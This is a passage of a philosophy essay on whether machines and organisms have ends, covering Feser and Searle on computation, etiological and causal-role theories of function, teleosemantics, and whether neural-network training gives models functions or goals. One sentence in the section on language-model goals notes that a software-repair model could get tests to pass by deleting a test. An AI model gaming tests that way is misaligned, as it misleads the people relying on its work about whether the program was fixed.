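Feser makes a similar argument using quus, a function invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Quus gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so 68 quus 57 is 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, her answers fit both functions, and Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. Feser holds that no physical feature of a computer determines whether it is adding or computing quus, however many of its outputs we examine.

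*Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, a computer scientist's reply, argues that the programming is in the wiring. A machine that returned 5 when given 68 and 57 would need different wiring from one that returned 125, and an engineer could trace the difference with enough effort. A reader of Feser's 2017 post argues that anyone who knew all the voltages and the laws of physics could predict every output. He adds that what a machine was meant to compute is a separate question from what it is computing.

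This is a good answer to the example as Kripke gives it, but an ordinary chip raises the problem again. Suppose an adding circuit stores each number in eight binary digits, so it can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 and 100, it returns 44, which is 300 − 256. We could say that it is an adder that goes wrong when the total is too large, or that it correctly computes the remainder after dividing the total by 256. Programmers have uses for both functions. We can work out from the full wiring diagram that the circuit will return 44, but not whether 44 is a mistake. *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."* comes close to conceding this when it remarks that bugs and features appear only when someone has a view of what the machine should be doing.

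Koons, drawing on work with Alexander Pruss, gives another reason why predictions don't settle the matter. He is discussing theories that define mental states by what a system would do in response to each input. Suppose someone is wearing a bomb that would explode if her brain received a certain input while in a certain state, and this never happens. Many of the statements about what she would do next are now false, but she still has a mind. Such theories therefore need an idea of what a system normally does, in the sense of what it is supposed to do. A calculator rigged to explode when someone enters 68 + 57 raises the same problem. Most of us would call it an adding machine with a bomb attached, but that relies on our knowing what calculators are for.

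The argument doesn't seem to apply to natural ends. A reader of Feser's post *Oderberg on final causes* (2016) objects that if physical facts can't determine whether a calculator adds, they can't determine what the water cycle is for either. Another reader replies that the water cycle doesn't represent anything, and we only have to identify it as the water cycle. The reply also seems right for salt's power to dissolve, since we don't have to interpret the dissolving as a symbol for something else.

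### Can the mechanism settle it?

Shagrir reports in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that many philosophers now prefer a mechanistic account of computation. In the best-known version, Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of manipulating its internal states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on the particular material. The states don't have to represent anything. A rock isn't a computer on this account because it has no parts organised to perform that function.

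A mechanist can say that the gate performs a single computation, and that AND and OR are our names for it. The gate distinguishes high from low voltage and outputs high only when both inputs are high. Suppose it controls a lock that opens on a high voltage, and each of two keys sends a high voltage when turned. We can say that the door opens if the first key *and* the second are turned, or that it stays shut if the first key *or* the second is not turned. Both descriptions are of the same door, and neither leaves out a fact about it.

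The labels can matter less in a larger circuit too. A full adder takes two binary digits and a carried digit and gives their sum as two digits. If we swap 0 and 1 on every wire, it still adds. For example, 1 + 1 + 0 = 10 becomes 0 + 0 + 1 = 01. We could make it compute something else by swapping the labels on its outputs alone, but that would be awkward if the outputs fed into another adder.

The mechanistic account therefore makes computation more objective than Searle allows, provided that computation requires nothing beyond physical organisation. Shagrir thinks it does, because on his semantic view what a system's states represent helps to determine what it computes. For the question of ends, though, the harder problem is where the mechanism gets its function. Piccinini explains functions by contributions to the goals of organisms, which for artefacts are the people who make or use them.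 If a chip has the function of computing because computing helps people, its organisation may determine which computation it performs, but the end is still imposed.

### Computation in brains and genomes

In *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (2016), his fullest treatment of the subject, Feser agrees with much of Searle's argument but concludes that nature has built-in ends, which modern philosophers usually deny. He thinks Searle's critics have failed to show that there could be computation in nature without such ends. He also thinks there are good reasons to believe that there is computation in nature, since biologists and neuroscientists find it useful to speak of information and programs. An algorithm is a set of steps towards an outcome, so a genome can contain one only if the organism's development really is directed at an outcome.

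Opponents can resist this without answering Searle. One reader of Feser's 2017 post says that naturalists are speaking metaphorically when they call the brain a computer. A mechanist might instead say that the physical organisation is enough. Still, Feser's argument has some force against anyone who accepts Searle's reasoning and believes that genomes literally contain programs.

Feser's concession doesn't extend to artefacts. In his later essay comparing Searle and Aristotle, he still says that computers have only derivative ends, because they lack the irreducible powers of a substance. For him, then, Searle's conclusion may be false of brains but is still true of computers. A brain and a chip could go through exactly the same steps, but only the brain's steps would be a computation by nature.

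The bacterium *E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, a better food, is absent. A biologist can describe this response as a logic gate and choose which condition to label 1, but the response serves to feed the cell efficiently whichever labels are chosen. A Thomist would say that this end comes from the whole organism, and that a laptop isn't the right kind of whole, so its gates have no comparable end unless people supply one.

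### From voltages to the next word

People train a language model to predict the next word, so it seems to have a more definite end than a single gate does. But describing the hardware as predicting words takes several steps of interpretation. The transistors switch currents on and off. Engineers treat the resulting voltages as binary digits, the digits as numbers, the numbers as scores for the entries in a vocabulary, and the highest-scoring entry as a guess about the next word in a text.

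Suppose that a separate computer converts the numbers into words, and someone replaces its list of words with a list of musical notes. The model's chips go through the same changes as before, but the output is now a tune instead of text. Even if we count the second computer as part of the system, so that the original system does put "cat" on the screen, the shape on the screen is a word only because people use it as one.

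Even if Place and Molnar were right about physical intentionality, it wouldn't close this gap. Molnar denied that physical powers represent anything, whereas a prediction has to represent what it predicts. In Oderberg's terms, a transistor's power is specific to switching and indifferent to whether the switching helps to predict a word or draw a spaceship in a video game. Those uses are circumstances of the switching, as the road and the stream beneath the falling rock are circumstances of its fall.

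Predictions can also be wrong when the hardware works perfectly. If the text continues with "mat" and the model gives its highest score to "hat", the prediction has failed, even though every part of the hardware may have done what it was supposed to do by Koons's standard. The powers of the materials, together with the wiring and the stored weights, explain why "hat" got the highest score, but not why "mat" would have been better.

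A model depends on the natural powers of its hardware, since nobody could run one on a material that responded to voltages at random. But for "predict the next word" to be the model's end, something must make agreement with the actual next word count as success. Its users' intentions can do that, in which case the end is imposed. The model's training might also do it, because agreement with the actual next word determined which changes to the weights were improvements, but the silicon's natural powers contain no record of that training.

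## How can a history of selection give a thing a function?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but nobody thinks making it is the heart's function. The difference is hard to find by examining a heart, since every beat does both. Etiological theories explain a thing's function by its history. On these theories, pumping is the heart's function because the pumping of earlier hearts helps explain why hearts exist now.

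### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The philosopher Larry Wright gave this idea its best-known early form in a 1973 article called "Functions". He proposed that the function of X is Z if two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts meet Wright's two conditions for having the function of pumping. They are there because they pump, and their pumping is a consequence of their being there. Thumping is also a consequence, but hearts aren't there because they thump. A dishwasher meets both conditions too, since it is in the kitchen because it washes dishes. Wright's "because" can cover evolution in the case of hearts and an owner's intentions in the case of the dishwasher.

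Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the later literature as refining Wright's idea, though he adds that several of the philosophers involved reject this description.

Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 that the formula counts too many effects as functions. In his example, as Butlin retells it, a hose leaks gas that poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the escaping gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's formula, letting out gas is therefore the leak's function, but most people would say that the leak is a fault and has no function.

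### Copies of earlier hearts

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, requires a more specific history. Roughly, a thing has F as its "proper function" if it meets these conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy.
- Those earlier things did F, partly because of the features it has copied from them.
- It exists because they did F.

A girl's heart meets all three conditions. She inherited the genes for it from ancestors whose hearts pumped, and if those hearts hadn't pumped, neither she nor her heart would exist. The leak fails the first condition because it isn't a copy of an earlier leak. Millikan's definition also covers instincts, words and customs, and under a separate clause, a thing can derive a function from whatever produced it.

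Every ancestral heart that pumped presumably also thumped, so a list of what hearts did and which animals survived wouldn't distinguish the two effects. We also have to ask which effect helped animals survive. It was pumping, because an animal with a silent pump would have done just as well, while one whose heart thumped without moving blood would have died.

In Karen Neander's version of the theory, set out in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Selection needs variation as well as inheritance, so if the heart's function is to pump blood, animals whose hearts pumped better must at some time have left more offspring than animals whose hearts pumped worse. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes strong versions of the theory, which require this kind of selection, from weak ones,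 which require only that the trait helped ancestors to reproduce and that their descendants inherited it. A useful inherited trait that never had a rival could therefore have a function on a weak version but not on a strong one.

William Harvey discovered in the seventeenth century that the heart circulates the blood, and he knew nothing about natural selection. Wright, Boorse and others concluded that selection can't be part of what "function" means. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, and not describing what people have in mind when they use the word. Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what functions are, just as people could identify water before they knew any chemistry. Neander thinks it is a mistake to defend the theory by giving up conceptual analysis. For her, the concept that matters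 is the one modern biologists use.

### Hearts that cannot pump

A diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function. Otherwise, its failure to pump wouldn't be a defect. Millikan's definition allows for this because it depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what the present heart can do. Wright's formula has more difficulty, since a heart that has stopped isn't there because it pumps. We could read him as talking about past hearts, but Millikan points out that he explicitly rejected that reading. She also denies that her analysis of function overlaps with his.

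She also rejects the idea that a defective heart is a heart only in a loose sense. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book. A thing can also have a function that most things of its kind fail to perform. Attracting a mate would still be the function of mating displays even if most of them failed to do it.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thinks that functions answer a different question, which is how a complex system manages to do what it does. An assembly line can make a product because each worker can do one task and they do the tasks in the right order. A worker's function is whatever task we mention in explaining what the line can do. In the same way, the heart's function is to pump when we are explaining how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste. More exactly, a part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing F, relative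 to an explanation of how *s* can do G, if:

- *x* can do F;
- the explanation is adequate, and it appeals in part to *x*'s ability to do F.

This is a causal-role function, and it depends on what we want to explain. Cummins accepts that the heart might function as a noise-maker in a psychological explanation that appealed to its regular thumps. But he doesn't think throbbing is a function of the heart just because the heart's beating explains the rhythm of the circulatory system's characteristic noise. He argues that talk of functions is worthwhile when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised, whereas explaining a noise by smaller noises achieves very little. He admits that there is no sharp boundary between the worthwhile cases and the rest.

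The causal-role definition has trouble with malfunction because it requires that *x* can do F. If a heart can't pump, pumping isn't its causal-role function, so it can't be failing to perform that function. Cummins accepts the requirement and deliberately leaves out what designers and users intend. Millikan answers with the example of a can opener that can't open any can, though opening cans is still its function. She suggests that Cummins has explained what it is to function *as* something, which is different from having a function. Clouds function as producers of rain in the water cycle, but on her view they have no purpose.

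A defender of causal roles can compare the heart with other hearts. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini report Brandon Conley's proposal that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. That seems right for one sick heart among many healthy ones. But if a disease weakened nearly every heart in a species, we would find little wrong with any one of them by comparing it with those of other living members. The comparison also requires a standard for which parts and systems count as similar, and Millikan doubts that resemblance can provide one, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being an oar.

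Cummins objects to etiological theories because he thinks that explaining why hearts are there by what they do cites something causally irrelevant, like explaining a building's height by the length of its shadow. A sundial's pointer does seem to be there because it tells the time, but only because someone put it there for that reason. Cummins imagines that a stone fell onto a mosaic when an old building collapsed, and that local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Nobody put the stone there, just as nobody put hearts in animals, so telling the time doesn't explain how the stone got there, even though that may now be its function.

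*Functional Analysis and Etiology* replies that functions can help causally explain why evolved structures are present. The pumping of ancestral hearts can explain how a heart came to exist, although its own pumping can't. Cummins's stone has no such ancestors. His objection therefore counts against a present-tense reading of Wright's formula but doesn't seem to affect Millikan's definition.

### Selection without offspring

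Some things last because of their effects even though they never reproduce. For example, a developing brain forms more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than it keeps, and which ones it keeps depends partly on their activity. Justin Garson's generalised theory, set out in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019), allows for such cases. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that led to its differential reproduction or retention within a population.

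Garson's theory requires a population, whose members are of the same type and affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Without this requirement, the theory would assign functions in some of the cases that Millikan excluded. Hard rocks on a beach, for example, outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves isn't their function. Synapses meet the requirement because they compete with one another. Rocks that merely lie on the same beach don't meet it, and neither does a single leak in a hose, which has nothing to compete with.

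The population requirement still allows some odd cases. Suppose a factory has fifty leaking hoses and one repairer, who gives up on any leak that makes him ill and moves on to another. Each leak that drives him off makes him more likely to mend the others, so the leaks affect one another's chances of surviving. Garson might have to say that the surviving leaks have the function of repelling repairers. He could perhaps accept this, since the leaks would be rather like weeds that survive in a garden because they sting.

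As Butlin explains, Nicholas Shea (2018) holds that a feature can get a function in more than one way. Natural selection and learning from feedback can each cause a feature to persist because of its effects, and on Shea's view the feature then has the function of producing those effects. Shea also counts contributions to an organism's own persistence, which brings him close to organisational theories. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. The link between seeing red and pecking persists because of what the pecking led to, so it has a function even if no other bird ever learned to do the same. The leak has no function because neither selection nor learning preserved it.

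Shea chose these processes because in nature both build complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, often by using internal representations. He wants to explain why cognitive scientists are justified in talking about representations, so he picks out the processes that produce them. This is a good reason for his purpose, but it is less clear that it tells us what functions are in general.

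Garson and Shea may not disagree about the bird. Unlike Shea, Garson needs to find a population, but he could look for one inside the bird, perhaps among competing connections in its brain.

### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how an internal state can represent something. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, introduce it as an answer to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose seeing a dog causes a certain brain state, and in poor light a horse causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse", and a person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. On a teleosemantic theory, the state represents what its function is to indicate. If its function is to indicate dogs, the horse causes an error, much as disease causes a heart to malfunction.

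The usual test case is a frog. Some cells in its eye respond to small dark moving things, and the frog snaps at whatever set them off. In a pond this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a pellet. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the frog has made a mistake, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog was right about the pellet and just failed to get a meal.

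Selection doesn't seem to decide between the two descriptions. Ancestral frogs caught flies by snapping at small dark moving things, and they got fed because those things were flies. The test that separated pumping from thumping doesn't help, because neither description picks out a mere side effect. The flies' appearance explains why the eye responded, since the frogs wouldn't have snapped at large pale flies, and their food value explains why the snapping was useful, since the frogs would have starved if the small dark things had been pellets.

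Supporters of teleosemantics therefore disagree about which stage determines what the signal means. Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. Snapping and digesting do their job only if food is there, so she takes the signal to mean something like "frog food". Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. Its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so she takes the signal to represent those. The signal misrepresents the pellet on Millikan's view but not on Neander's.

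The heart has several functions in the same way. It contracts, which moves blood, which delivers oxygen, and ancestral hearts helped their owners by doing all three. A heart surgeon might say its function is to contract and a lung specialist that it is to deliver oxygen, without disagreeing. The choice of description matters more for the frog because it determines whether the frog is wrong. The history of selection makes it fairly clear that the frog's visual system has a function, but much less clear what its signals mean.

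### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. Philosophers call the duplicate Swampman. Millikan discusses a similar case, in which a double of the reader suddenly appears in the next seat. She accepts that, on her definition, the double's heart doesn't have the function of circulating blood, nor its eyes that of helping it find its way. When it scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either. On Cummins's theory, the double's organs would have the same functions as the reader's.

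Many people think Millikan's answer must be wrong. If the double's heart stopped a minute later, a paramedic would treat it as a failing heart. Millikan has to deny that the heart is defective, because she holds that nothing in the double falls under any norm.

She again replies that she is giving a theoretical definition. The double is like fool's gold, which can deceive people who know how to use the word "gold". The double has all the signs by which we recognise purposes, and nothing in the real world has ever had such signs without the right history. Her case doesn't rest wholly on how unlikely the double is. She argues that a double wouldn't change what a purpose is, just as litmus paper turning red in a neutral liquid under some strange conditions wouldn't change what acidity is.

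Shea's view makes the result easier to accept. According to Landau and Keren, he agrees that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from what happens. Butlin likewise accepts that Swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent.

Dong and Piccinini give a less fanciful example. A new mutation allows a bacterium to digest a sugar that its ancestors couldn't use. The ability helps the bacterium at once, but on the selected-effects theory it has no function until selection has acted on it. Millikan's comparison with fool's gold is less helpful here, since useful mutations do happen. A defender of the theory has to say that the ability begins as a lucky accident and acquires a function later. That position is tolerable, but it means that a trait can benefit an organism without having the function of doing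 so.

### Are these functions intrinsic?

Metaphysicians often call a property intrinsic if any exact duplicate of a thing would share it. A person's mass is intrinsic in this sense, but being someone's grandchild is not. Etiological functions are not intrinsic either, because an exact duplicate without the same history of selection would lack them.

In the dispute about machines, by contrast, a thing's intrinsic ends are those it has because of what it is. Etiological functions in animals don't depend on what anyone wants, since hearts were pumping long before people existed. It is harder to say whether a heart has its function because of what it is, since that depends on whether its history is part of what it is.

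Millikan thinks that a heart's history is part of what makes it a heart. We group hearts together by their function and not by their present properties, which is why a heart that can't pump still belongs with the others. She takes a similar view of species. Mice must be born of mice, and if a fish gave birth to something like a mouse, we wouldn't know which conditions were normal for it. On this view, the organ in the double's chest isn't strictly a heart because it lacks the right history, and every real heart has the function of pumping because of what it is.

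A Thomist who agrees with Feser that ends don't depend on remote origins would say that if Swampman has a human form, his heart is for pumping from the moment he appears. An etiological function also isn't an inner source of change, as Aristotle requires a nature to be, because it doesn't change anything. Swampman's heart beats exactly as well as the original's without one. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) grants a similar point, that selected functions lack the relevant causal power in the working of the body, but argues that physiologists still have good reason to refer to them when explaining how the body works.

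Millikan thinks people resist the appeal to history because they model all purposes on conscious intention and assume that what we intend is wholly present to the mind. A fact about evolution couldn't be present in that way. She replies that the assumption is false even of intentions, and cites arguments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge that what people mean by their words depends partly on the world outside their heads. This may persuade someone who already doubts that people fully know their own minds, but it doesn't answer the Thomist, who never thought that a root's end was present to any mind in the root.

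By Thomist standards, then, these functions are neither imposed nor intrinsic. Unless they are merely apparent, they would belong in the row that Feser's critics think is missing from his comparison with Searle.

### Does selection need ends already?

An Aristotelian can argue that selection couldn't be the original source of ends, because it acts on organisms that already feed, grow and reproduce. On this view, a better heart was an advantage because the animal was already directed towards staying alive, and selection would only spread organs that served ends the animal already had. Dong and Piccinini reach a related position without Aristotle's metaphysics. They hold that functions are regular contributions to the goals of organisms, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A trait can make such a contribution, they argue, whether or not selection favoured it.

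Naturalists, who want to explain functions by ordinary causes, can reply that selection requires only copies that vary and leave different numbers of further copies. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's laboratory put RNA from a virus into test tubes with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. Strands that were copied faster took over, and they were much shorter than the originals. An Aristotelian may point out that the enzyme came from a virus that infects living cells, but the competition didn't depend on the strands having any ends.

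If selection works without ends, the Aristotelian can argue that it produces only as-if ends. Selection is a sort of sieve, and a sieve that lets small stones through doesn't give them the end of falling. Selection explains why most hearts are good at pumping, but the Aristotelian can deny that this means a heart is supposed to pump. Searle makes a similar argument in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). In his view, we discover that the heart pumps blood, but we call this its function because we value life and survival. If we valued thumping most, we would say that the heart's function was to thump.

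Searle's example doesn't refute the etiological theory, because what people value can't change which effect of earlier hearts explains why there are hearts today. The comparison with as-if ends also fails. Animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped, but the water in a valley didn't get there by earlier water running downhill and leaving copies of itself.

But this history provides only a thin standard. On this account, a heart is supposed to pump in the sense that it is descended from hearts that pumped and exists because they did. This doesn't imply that pumping is good for the animal, or that anything in the heart is directed towards pumping. An Aristotelian will therefore object that the theory leaves out what makes something an end. The naturalist will reply that biologists need to tell functions from side effects, explain why organs exist and recognise defective ones, and can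 do all this without a stronger kind of end.

Feser is right that biologists rely on the idea of function, but this doesn't show they rely on his version of it. The new mutation gives him some support, since the bacterium benefits from its ability before selection has acted. Both sides would call a failing heart in an ordinary animal defective, so that case supports neither. They disagree about the double, because a Thomist could call its failing heart diseased and Millikan could not.

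## Does training a neural network confer functions on it?

A critic of the Thomists who wants to extend etiological functions from hearts to the parts of a neural network needs training to resemble selection in the relevant ways. Theorists of function disagree about which ways are relevant. They all require something to have lasted or spread because of its effects, but Neander also requires variation, and Garson requires a population.

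### Selection with and without rivals

The common training methods all meet the requirement about effects. In the one-weight network described earlier, whose target was 1, a weight of 0.5 gave a wrong prediction, so training changed it. Once the weight is exactly 1, the prediction is right and the gradient is 0, so the weight stays there for as long as training continues. The weight persists because of its effect, which is a correct prediction.

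Variation is harder to find in training. In nature, animals with weaker hearts lived and left fewer offspring. Gradient descent instead works on a single set of weights and calculates which way to move them. When it moved the weight from 0.5 to 0.6, it didn't first test 0.4 and find a higher loss. The gradient implies that 0.4 would have been worse, but no network with that weight ever existed.

An evolutionary algorithm is much closer to natural selection. It keeps many networks at once, runs each of them on the task, discards those that do badly and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others. In reinforcement learning, the variation is among actions rather than networks. The system tries an action, and training makes that action more likely if it leads to a reward. The actions compete, since their probabilities have to add up to 1. If a reward raises the probability of turning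 left from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of turning right falls to 0.4.

| Method | Does it try out rivals? | Is there a population? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | No, it calculates a direction | Not of networks, though perhaps of parts |
| Random changes to one network | Yes, one at a time | At most the network and its altered version |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Yes, many at once | Yes, of networks |
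| Reinforcement learning | Yes, among actions | Perhaps of actions |

### Two routes to the same weights

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove that training a single network by small random changes approaches gradient descent with random noise added as the changes get smaller. Their procedure adds a random number to every weight and keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by an amount Δ, the change is kept with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is positive and a larger β makes keeping it less likely. The corresponding learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the random numbers.

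The one-weight network shows why. At a weight of 0.5, its loss is 0.25. For simplicity, each random change is either +0.01 or −0.01, with equal probability, and β is 10.

- Raising the weight to 0.51 lowers the loss to 0.2401, so the procedure always keeps this change.
- Lowering it to 0.49 raises the loss to 0.2601, and the procedure keeps this change with a probability of about 0.904.

On average, each trial therefore moves the weight by ½ × 0.01 − ½ × 0.904 × 0.01, or about 0.00048. The variance of the changes is 0.0001, so the formula gives a learning rate of 10 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.0005. The gradient is −1, so gradient descent at that rate would raise the weight by 0.0005. The small difference between the two results disappears as the changes shrink. Whitelam and colleagues also observed the correspondence in simulations with changes of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

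This result weakens the objection that gradient descent can't confer functions because it calculates its changes to the weights. Blind trial and error, with a filter that favours lower losses, would on average have taken the weights along the same path. If the filter can give a weight a function, it seems arbitrary to say that a faster method of reaching the same weight can't.

But the result doesn't show that gradient descent is natural selection. Etiological theories base functions on what actually happened, and the two procedures have different histories even when they end with the same weights, since only the evolutionary one produces rejected variants. Whitelam and colleagues also point out that their procedure needs no population, and that more complicated evolutionary schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. The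 proof therefore connects gradient descent to the version of evolution least like biological evolution.

Averaging over many runs doesn't create the missing population either. The runs are independent, like Garson's rocks on a beach, so a good network in one doesn't make a bad network in another any less likely to last. Within a single run there may be a very small population, because the current network and its altered version compete for one place, but gradient descent has no such population.

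### Garson's verdict and Shea's

On Garson's theory, evolutionary algorithms can clearly give networks functions. Someone who wants to say the same of gradient descent has to look for a population inside the network, as Garson does with the synapses in a brain. The parts of a network do affect one another. Suppose a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, predicts (*a* + *b*)*x*, and the target is 1 when *x* is 1. If *b* stays fixed at 0, training takes *a* to 1. If both start at 0 and can change, each stops at 0.5, because the other has removed half of the error.

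Still, neither weight drives the other out. Competition is more obvious when engineers use weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 1%, a weight that makes no difference to the loss almost disappears within 500 steps. A weight lasts only if the gradient keeps pushing it back up, and the strength of that push depends on how much the other weights already reduce the loss. This is quite like the competition between synapses, so Garson could plausibly assign functions to the parts of such a network.

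On Garson's account, it is doubtful whether the parts of a network trained without weight decay have functions. But it would be odd if turning off this setting deprived them of functions when they went on doing the same work for the same reason. Garson added the population requirement to exclude cases like the rocks, and it may exclude too much when we apply it to learning.

Shea's theory gives a simpler answer, since it counts learning from feedback as a source of functions and doesn't require rivals or a population. Butlin, who builds on Shea, lists the elements of such learning: a system with features that can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. Training has all of these, at least if a data set and a program that calculates the loss can count as an environment. So on Shea's theory,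 gradient descent can give a network functions.

Butlin adds that every real form of learning came from either natural selection or design, so learning itself has a function. He thinks this should make us more confident that standards of success apply to what learning produces. This distinguishes training from the leak in the gas hose, which nothing had the function of preserving. But a Thomist could object that this extra support comes partly from people.

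### Pandas and points

AlexNet, the image classifier that Butlin compares with a heart, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. After some training, a pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to give a high probability to the label "panda". Training preserves the weights that produce this effect because the pattern correlates with pandas. According to the theory just described, those weights have the function of getting pictures of pandas labelled as pandas, and they fail to perform it if the network labels a panda as a badger.

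This arrangement also satisfies the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for agency. Dretske held that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with something in the environment. Butlin thinks these conditions are too weak, since AlexNet meets them without pursuing anything. He adds the condition that learning must be sensitive to how an output affects what the system encounters next.

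His example of a system that passes is DQN, the program that learned Atari games. It keeps an estimate, written Q(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow in total if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate by a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward it has just received. Q(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

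In a hypothetical game, picking up a key earns nothing but lets the player open a door with points behind it. The program estimates the value of picking up the key at 4. It picks up the key, receives no reward, and is then in front of the door, where it estimates the value of the best action, opening the door, at 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. Picking up the key was worth more than the program had estimated, so it raises the estimate. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the new estimate is 4.5.

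Credit then passes back to earlier moves. Suppose climbing a ladder to reach the key also earns no points, and the program values climbing at 2. Before the correction, climbing would have produced an error of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. Now it produces 0.9 × 4.5 − 2 = 2.05. After enough games, the program will climb the ladder because of points several moves away. AlexNet's training has nothing that corresponds to Q(*s′*, *a′*), since the loss for one picture doesn't depend on which picture comes next.

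Butlin attributes functions to features of DQN, such as a combination of weights. Butlin also attributes a goal to DQN as a whole, because the whole system produces a series of actions and is affected by their consequences.

He also excludes some systems that receive rewards. In a bandit problem, a program learns which of several actions brings the most reward, but its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. It can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another, so solving bandit problems doesn't make it an agent.

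### Do language models now have goals?

Butlin denied in 2022 that next-word predictors were agents. To be an agent, he said, a model would need training in which its outputs affected later inputs, and a way of evaluating whole sequences of outputs.

Developers now give many models extensive training of this kind. Suppose a model is learning to repair software. It runs the program's tests, reads an error message, edits a file and runs the tests again, and it gets a reward only if the tests pass at the end. The first test run brings no reward itself, but training makes the model more likely to do it because it produces the error message that leads to the repair. This case has the same structure as the example of the key and the door, and the model seems to meet both of Butlin's requirements.

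Many of these methods reward or penalise all the steps that led to the final result, whereas DQN passes credit back one step at a time. This difference shouldn't matter to Butlin, who regards a similar method, Monte Carlo control, as enough for agency. Monte Carlo control records the total reward that follows each action, without estimating which situation the action leads to.

It is less clear what he should say about a model that writes a single reply, receives a score for it and then starts afresh on a new question. If the whole reply counts as one output, the model faces something like a bandit problem and has no goal. If each word counts as an output, every word becomes part of the input for the next, and the score applies to the whole sequence. The second description seems better for a model that works through a long calculation before answering, since the early steps are useful only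 for what they make possible later.

Most people use models whose weights no longer change. Butlin doesn't think this takes away a system's goals, because its outputs still result from the right sort of learning. His denial therefore still applies to a model that has only learned to predict text, but no longer to many of the systems people use. His account doesn't always make the goal obvious, though. The model that repairs software may have the goal of fixing the program or just of getting the tests to pass, which it could do without fixing the program if it can delete a test.

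### Heads that copy

The parts of a language model could have functions even if the whole model had no goals. Induction heads, a kind of attention head, are a good candidate. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is a word or part of a word, and copies whatever followed it. If a story begins "Mrs Okafor unlocked the shop" and the word "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head will make "Okafor" a more likely next word.

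The copying takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Mrs" preceded it. The induction head, in the later layer, searches these records for "Mrs", finds the position of "Okafor" and raises the score of that token. The method works for names the model has never seen, because it doesn't require any information about the name.

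*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. One-layer models, which can't combine heads to form induction heads, didn't show the same sudden improvement. In small models, disabling the induction heads removed much of this ability. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

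Disabling a head shows what it contributes now, which is enough to establish a causal-role function. An etiological function also requires that the head is there because it copies. The timing supports this, and so does the way training works. Copying lowers the loss on any text that repeats itself, and gradient descent strengthens weights that lower the loss. The head also uses electricity and warms a chip, but those effects don't explain why it formed, because they don't affect the gradient.

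An induction head can produce a wrong prediction without malfunctioning. If Mrs Okafor's story continues with the arrival of Mrs Lindqvist, the head will still favour "Okafor". It has copied correctly, but copying didn't help here. Suppose instead that rounding the model's weights to compress it makes the head copy the token one place too far along, so that it favours "unlocked". On an etiological theory, the head is malfunctioning, because it still has the function of copying what followed "Mrs" and is failing to perform it. Cummins would have to say that it has lost the function along with the ability.

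Few components have such a clear job, and it is easy to attribute functions too freely. A head may respond strongly to French text because it helps with French, because it tracks accented letters, or by accident. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein argue similarly that a neuron's responses in the brain aren't enough to determine what the neuron does. In a network, we would also need to know whether the head's response affects the output, and whether that effect helps explain why training left the head as it is. A part that fails these tests may have no function, even if its responses show an interesting correlation.

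### Words or the world?

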